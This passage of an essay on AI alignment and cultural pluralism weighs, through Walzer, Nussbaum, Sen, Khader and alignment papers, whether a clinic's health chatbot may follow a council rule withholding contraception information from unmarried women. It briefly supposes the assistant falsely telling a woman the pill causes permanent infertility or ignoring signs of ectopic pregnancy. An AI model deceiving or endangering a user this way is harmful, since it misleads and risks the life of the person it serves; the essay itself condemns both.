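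Owning more of the technology would give a Nation some of the control that data sovereignty does not. A Nation with its own model and data centre could decide what its health chatbot says, and no company could change the model without its consent. It would also have to pay for the engineers, electricity and replacement chips. Some Nations could share these costs, but they would then need to agree on who controls the shared system. Even a Nation that could afford all of this would govern only its own chatbot, and people inside and outside the Nation would still ask companies' chatbots about its dead.

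## What limits outsiders may set on a community's criteria

A community that controls its own chatbot can use that control against some of its members. Suppose a community's clinic runs a health chatbot in the community's language. Before writing the chatbot's criteria, the community's council held open meetings, spoke to women separately and recorded how many people supported each proposal. Most members, including most of the women, want the chatbot to withhold information about contraception and pregnancy from unmarried women and send them to their parents. An unmarried nineteen-year-old woman then asks the chatbot how to avoid getting pregnant.

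The council has already consulted well, so better consultation would not solve this problem. If the woman came from a neighbouring town and only used the same clinic, the answer would be fairly easy, since the argument from authority gives a people a say only over its own affairs. But she is a member of the community, and belongs to a minority within it that the majority can outvote. The developer supplying the assistant has to decide whether to build the rule into it.

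### What "who are we to judge?" can mean

Someone who thinks the developer should follow the rule may ask, "Who are we to judge?" This could mean that morality is relative to culture, so withholding the information is right in this community if the community approves of it. It could mean that outsiders judge badly, perhaps because they misunderstand what the rule does. Or it could mean that outsiders lack standing to enforce their judgement, even when it is correct.

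Relativism is a poor basis for self-determination. If right and wrong depend on each culture's approval, a company whose own culture approves of overriding foreign customs does nothing wrong when it overrides this community's customs. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in *Morality* (1972), where he pointed out that such relativists treat tolerance as a duty for everyone. A community that objects to interference is also claiming that the company wrongs it, whatever people in California think. And relativism doesn't settle whose approval counts when the unmarried women disagree with the council.

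The claims about judgement and standing are enough, just as a patient can refuse an operation without believing that medical facts vary from patient to patient.

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer, who defended self-determination as a universal value, contrasts two kinds of universalism in *Nation and Universe* (1989). "Covering-law" universalism holds that there is one correct way of life for everybody. "Reiterative" universalism holds that certain experiences, such as liberation from oppression, are good for every people, but that each has its own version. Walzer finds this second kind in the biblical prophet Amos, where God reminds the Israelites that he also brought the Philistines and the Syrians out of other lands. "Every people has a right to self-determination" is a law for all peoples, but it cannot specify what any of them will choose.

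Walzer thinks he has to defend self-determination even though peoples will often choose wrongly. A relativist could not call their choices wrong. In his view, outsiders may criticise a people's choice and urge them to change it, but may not interfere by force unless the choice injures or threatens the lives and liberties of the outsiders or other innocent people. He applies the same argument to individuals, who should also have lives of their own. The nineteen-year-old therefore has a claim against the community under the same principle that protects the community from the developer.

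A developer who refuses to build the rule may be declining to take part rather than enforcing anything, like a nurse who won't keep information from a patient. Her lack of standing to enforce therefore restrains her less than it would restrain a foreign government. It restrains her more if no other assistant works in the community's language, because the community would then have to accept her terms or go without an assistant.

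### Nussbaum's list

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are actually able to do and be, rather than by their income or satisfaction. They disagree about whether philosophers should list the capabilities that every society owes its members.

*Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) lists ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Nussbaum holds that a society is not fully just if it leaves any citizen below an appropriate threshold in any of them. Bodily health includes reproductive health, and bodily integrity includes reproductive choice, so the council's rule conflicts with at least two of the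 ten.

Nussbaum's main argument against Sen is that praising freedom in general cannot settle conflicts between freedoms. A law against marital rape takes away a freedom that husbands have long claimed, and a just society should be able to say that this freedom was never worth protecting. At the clinic, somebody has to decide whether parents' freedom to choose what their daughters learn matters more than a daughter's freedom to learn about her own body.

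Nussbaum also agrees with Sen that people's preferences can adapt to unjust conditions. The women who supported the rule may have done so because nobody had offered them an alternative. A developer could misuse this argument to dismiss any woman who disagrees with the developer, as Okin did with Orthodox Jewish women. Nussbaum's version is less open to misuse because it protects women's options and leaves the choice to them.

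Nussbaum's list leaves room for local variation. She expects to revise it, and keeps the items abstract so that each society can specify them. A free speech law that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive in the United States. The list is for political purposes only and has no religious or metaphysical foundation, so people of different faiths can accept it. It includes the freedoms of speech, association and conscience, which protect differences of opinion. It requires societies to provide capabilities, but not to make people use them. The Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics, can still support everyone's right to vote. Nussbaum also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She would recommend it to every state, but allow military or economic sanctions only in very grave cases involving crimes against humanity.

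On this view, the community could change much about the assistant's answer, but the nineteen-year-old should still be able to get one. The assistant could use modest language, explain the community's teaching on sex before marriage, offer to arrange a talk with an older woman, and raise the subject only when asked. A woman who believes contraception is wrong would lose nothing, because she would not have to use it. The list sets no minimum age, and a society could reasonably treat a twelve-year-old girl differently.

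The harm also depends on whether the woman can get an answer elsewhere. The assistant's silence does little harm if a nurse in the next room would answer her privately, but it takes away most of her ability to choose if the assistant is the only source she can consult without her father finding out. A developer can't tell from the wording of the rule which situation she is in.

### Sen's case for public reasoning

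Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, replied to Nussbaum that it would be a mistake to build a "mausoleum" for one fixed and final list, though he doesn't dispute that health and education matter everywhere. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives three reasons. People need lists for different purposes, and the Human Development Index, which he helped to design, used a very short one because it had to rely on available statistics. Conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic education and health, but access to the internet later became important too. And discussion can reveal freedoms that earlier lists missed, such as freedom from fixed family roles, which feminist economists brought to attention.

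A list also doesn't determine how much each item should count, and no single ranking would be right everywhere. Sen thinks being well fed should have priority where people are dying of hunger, and shelter where they have food but no homes.

Sen wants to settle such matters by public reasoning, which demands more than a vote. A claim has to survive criticism from people who are free to disagree and have enough information, and the discussion has to include views from other societies. Sen takes the last condition from Adam Smith, who thought people could judge their own sentiments only by viewing them from a distance. Sen also observes that "foreign" criticism often matches what dissenters at home are already saying. A developer who objects to the rule should find out whether some of the community's own unmarried women already object to it.

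The council's rule does badly by this standard because it keeps information about contraception from the people it affects most, who need that information to discuss contraception properly. This objection doesn't depend on any list of capabilities. If the unmarried women at the meetings had never learned how contraception works, their support for the rule was uninformed. The rule would also leave the next generation unable to reconsider it.

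Sen distinguishes the opportunities people have from the process by which they come to act. If the authorities order a woman to go out for the evening, they violate her freedom even if she was going out anyway. Similarly, a young woman who would have asked her mother about contraception still loses something if the assistant leaves her no alternative.

Nussbaum can condemn the rule before the community discusses it, while Sen would want the discussion first. They might also disagree after it. Suppose every woman learns the facts, the discussion is open, and most still support the rule. Nussbaum would say that the majority cannot give up the capability of a woman who objects, because each person counts as an end. Sen's answer is less certain, since he hasn't said in advance how much weight her objection should have.

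*Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson 2016) argues that Sen's position is less open than it looks. Sen treats deliberation as valuable before people have deliberated about whether it is, so he is also committed in advance to the capabilities they need to take part. These would surely include some education, and arguably access to the facts under discussion. If Jansson is right, Sen has a short list of required capabilities, and he and Nussbaum disagree mainly about its length and who may change it.

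Another difficulty is that not every culture values open debate among equals. To show that democratic ideas are not uniquely Western, Sen quotes Nelson Mandela's memory of meetings at the regent's house in Mqhekezweni, in South Africa, where everyone who wanted to speak did so. Sen doesn't quote Mandela's remark, in the same passage of his autobiography, that women were treated as second-class citizens. The meetings are good evidence that open debate has African roots, but they don't show that it included people like the nineteen-year-old.

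### Walzer's thin morality

Walzer begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with a television picture of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about Czech culture but understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies, arbitrary arrests and privileges for the party elite. He calls what he shared with them thin morality. Thick morality is everything else a society has learned from its history about how to live. When the marchers later designed a health care system, they would draw on their thick morality and would not expect foreigners to copy the result.

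Walzer argues that morality is thick from the beginning, rather than something people everywhere build from a few thin principles. The thin part becomes visible when people in trouble appeal to strangers. He suspects that a list of what all societies share would consist mostly of prohibitions, on murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny.

Walzer also denies that fair procedures are part of this minimum. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed rules of discussion meant to suit any culture, but Walzer replied that rules designed to make speakers free and equal already contain much of a democratic way of life. The same objection applies to Sen. In a community where parents speak for their daughters, giving each daughter an equal voice is a large change, so it isn't a neutral starting point.

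Some versions of the clinic's rule are clearly wrong under thin morality. If the assistant tells the woman that contraceptive pills will make her permanently infertile, it deceives her. If she describes sharp pain and bleeding early in a pregnancy, she may have an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, and she could die if the assistant says nothing. But if the assistant openly declines to discuss contraception, a critic and a defender who agree that oppression is wrong could still disagree about whether this is oppression or a custom about who teaches young women.

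Walzer's remedy is criticism from within. In *Maximalism and the Social Critic*, a chapter of the same book, he says that critics usually hold a society to ideals it already professes. Medieval lords claimed to serve and protect those below them, and people eventually asked why the lords so rarely did. An unmarried woman could likewise ask how a council that promises to protect its daughters can leave them ignorant of the risks they face.

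In the same chapter, Walzer imagines a universal Office of Social Criticism, whose trained staff apply the same principles to every country. He objects that even people who read the same moral philosophy disagree about which theory is best. He concludes that the members of a society have to settle most disputes themselves, though outsiders may make suggestions. An AI company's policy team has more power than Walzer's office, because it can apply its principles in millions of conversations without persuading anyone.

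### Khader's opposition to oppression

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to keep a universal standard without imposing one way of life. In her 2018 book *Decolonizing Universalism*, she defines feminism as opposition to sexist oppression. According to Herr's (2019) review, Khader argues that Western feminists have added values this opposition doesn't require, such as economic independence, freedom from tradition and the abolition of gender roles. In her own standard, Khader describes what is wrong but leaves open what a just society would look like.

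Khader judges practices mainly by their effects. LSE's *Book Review* (2020) gives her example of projects that help women earn money. When women are already responsible for the home, men may respond by contributing less to the household, leaving the women with more work. A developer who assumed that independence always helps women would miss this.

Khader also defends some kinds of power that women exercise through traditional roles. A rule that sent young women to older women for advice could therefore be acceptable if the older women gave them the facts. The council's rule looks worse if the assistant answers unmarried men's questions about contraception. Men would then have the information while women bore most of the risk, and a critic could object to this without treating the independent Western woman as an ideal. The developer would also have a reason not to override the rule if fathers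 would respond by taking away their daughters' phones, because the young women would then lose access to other information too.

Herr doubts that Khader escapes Western assumptions. Khader needs indicators of disadvantage and treats the existing list of human rights as the closest available, though many scholars consider that list Western. Herr also argues that nobody can tell what counts as sexist oppression without knowing the context, and that Khader lets outsiders overrule women who are satisfied with the progress they have made. These are good reasons to distrust a developer's quick verdict, but they don't support relativism. Herr also wants a universal theory and objects that Khader's isn't yet universal enough.

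### Where alignment theorists draw the line

The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought this problem into AI research in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into AI. In his view, people would have reason to resent having someone else's theory imposed on them. He discussed three ways to find such principles, which lead to different conclusions about the clinic.

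One way to set limits is to look for values that people already share for different reasons, as many do with human rights. The United Nations convention on discrimination against women, adopted in 1979, calls for access to information on family planning, and nearly every state has joined it. But many states attached reservations to its article on marriage and the family, so their agreement is weaker than one would expect from the number of members.

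Gabriel's second suggestion comes from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. People who might turn out to be the nineteen-year-old would probably reject the rule. In experiments that Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues published in 2023, people who didn't know their position in a group chose to have an AI assistant help the worst-off member more often than those who did. A defender could reply that the veil also hides the religious commitments that lead members to support the rule.

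The third approach is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method. In this community, that would approve the rule.

Shared values may also be scarcer than Gabriel's first approach requires. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as more people are included. If each of twenty communities independently has a 90% chance of accepting a limit, the chance that all twenty accept it is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. Real communities do not decide independently, and they are far more likely to agree on some limits, such as a ban on murder. But a developer who waited for unanimity would still have few limits to apply.

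*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that developers should train AI for competence within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let communities vary the rest. Kazeev and Phan reject negotiation as a way to set these constraints, because parties whose values violate them might approve the violation. They also distinguish omitting information from asserting something false. When a law requires a model to omit information, they want the model to comply as narrowly as possible and, where it legally can, tell the user that a legal requirement affected the answer.

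By extension, the clinic's assistant could never tell the woman that the pill causes permanent infertility. But it could refuse to discuss contraception if the law required this, as long as it told her why. Kazeev and Phan's floor therefore protects her from lies more than from ignorance. Nussbaum's list would protect her from both, but it is harder to defend to people who reject Nussbaum's view of reproductive choice.

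Other theorists focus on the process. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that AI should keep real conflicts of value visible. An assistant that followed this advice could tell the woman that members of her community disagree about the rule. Bao and colleagues propose first applying hard constraints such as safety and privacy, which someone still has to choose, and then sending lasting disagreements to an accountable body. They count anyone whose welfare or rights a decision materially affects as a legitimate stakeholder, which would include the unmarried women whatever the council thought.

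*Justice After Identity* (2026) calls for a procedure that can distinguish legitimate pluralism from preventable harm, and warns that models may settle on safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield. Everyone at the clinic could accept "Respect families and support women's health," for example, but that principle would not determine what the assistant should tell the nineteen-year-old.

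### Limits that a few companies choose

AI companies already set limits of this kind. Anthropic's 2026 constitution lets businesses restrict the topics that Claude discusses. Whatever the business says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. At the clinic, Claude could follow the council's rule about contraception, but it would have to tell users that it was declining to help and could not ignore signs of an ectopic pregnancy.

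These limits are close to Walzer's thin morality, and a company can defend them to almost anyone. The more a limit depends on a particular view of the good life, the more it matters who chose it. A company would need a much stronger argument to require the assistant to answer questions about contraception, and a stronger one still to have it encourage young women to become independent of their parents.

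Bao and colleagues' objection to the influence of a few organisations also applies to these limits. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes work on "pluralistic alignment" in which different stakeholders set their own targets, and cites the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's proposal to settle who has the authority to choose values in which contexts. This would take some decisions away from companies. But the council and the nineteen-year-old both have a stake in the same assistant, and letting each set a target would not settle whose target the assistant should follow.

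A company that set no limits would give the council unlimited power over what the assistant tells the nineteen-year-old. The company can instead publish its limits with the reasons for them, and let an independent body that includes women from such communities hear objections. The council could argue to this body that the company had misunderstood the council's rule. The nineteen-year-old would need a way to complain without her parents finding out.
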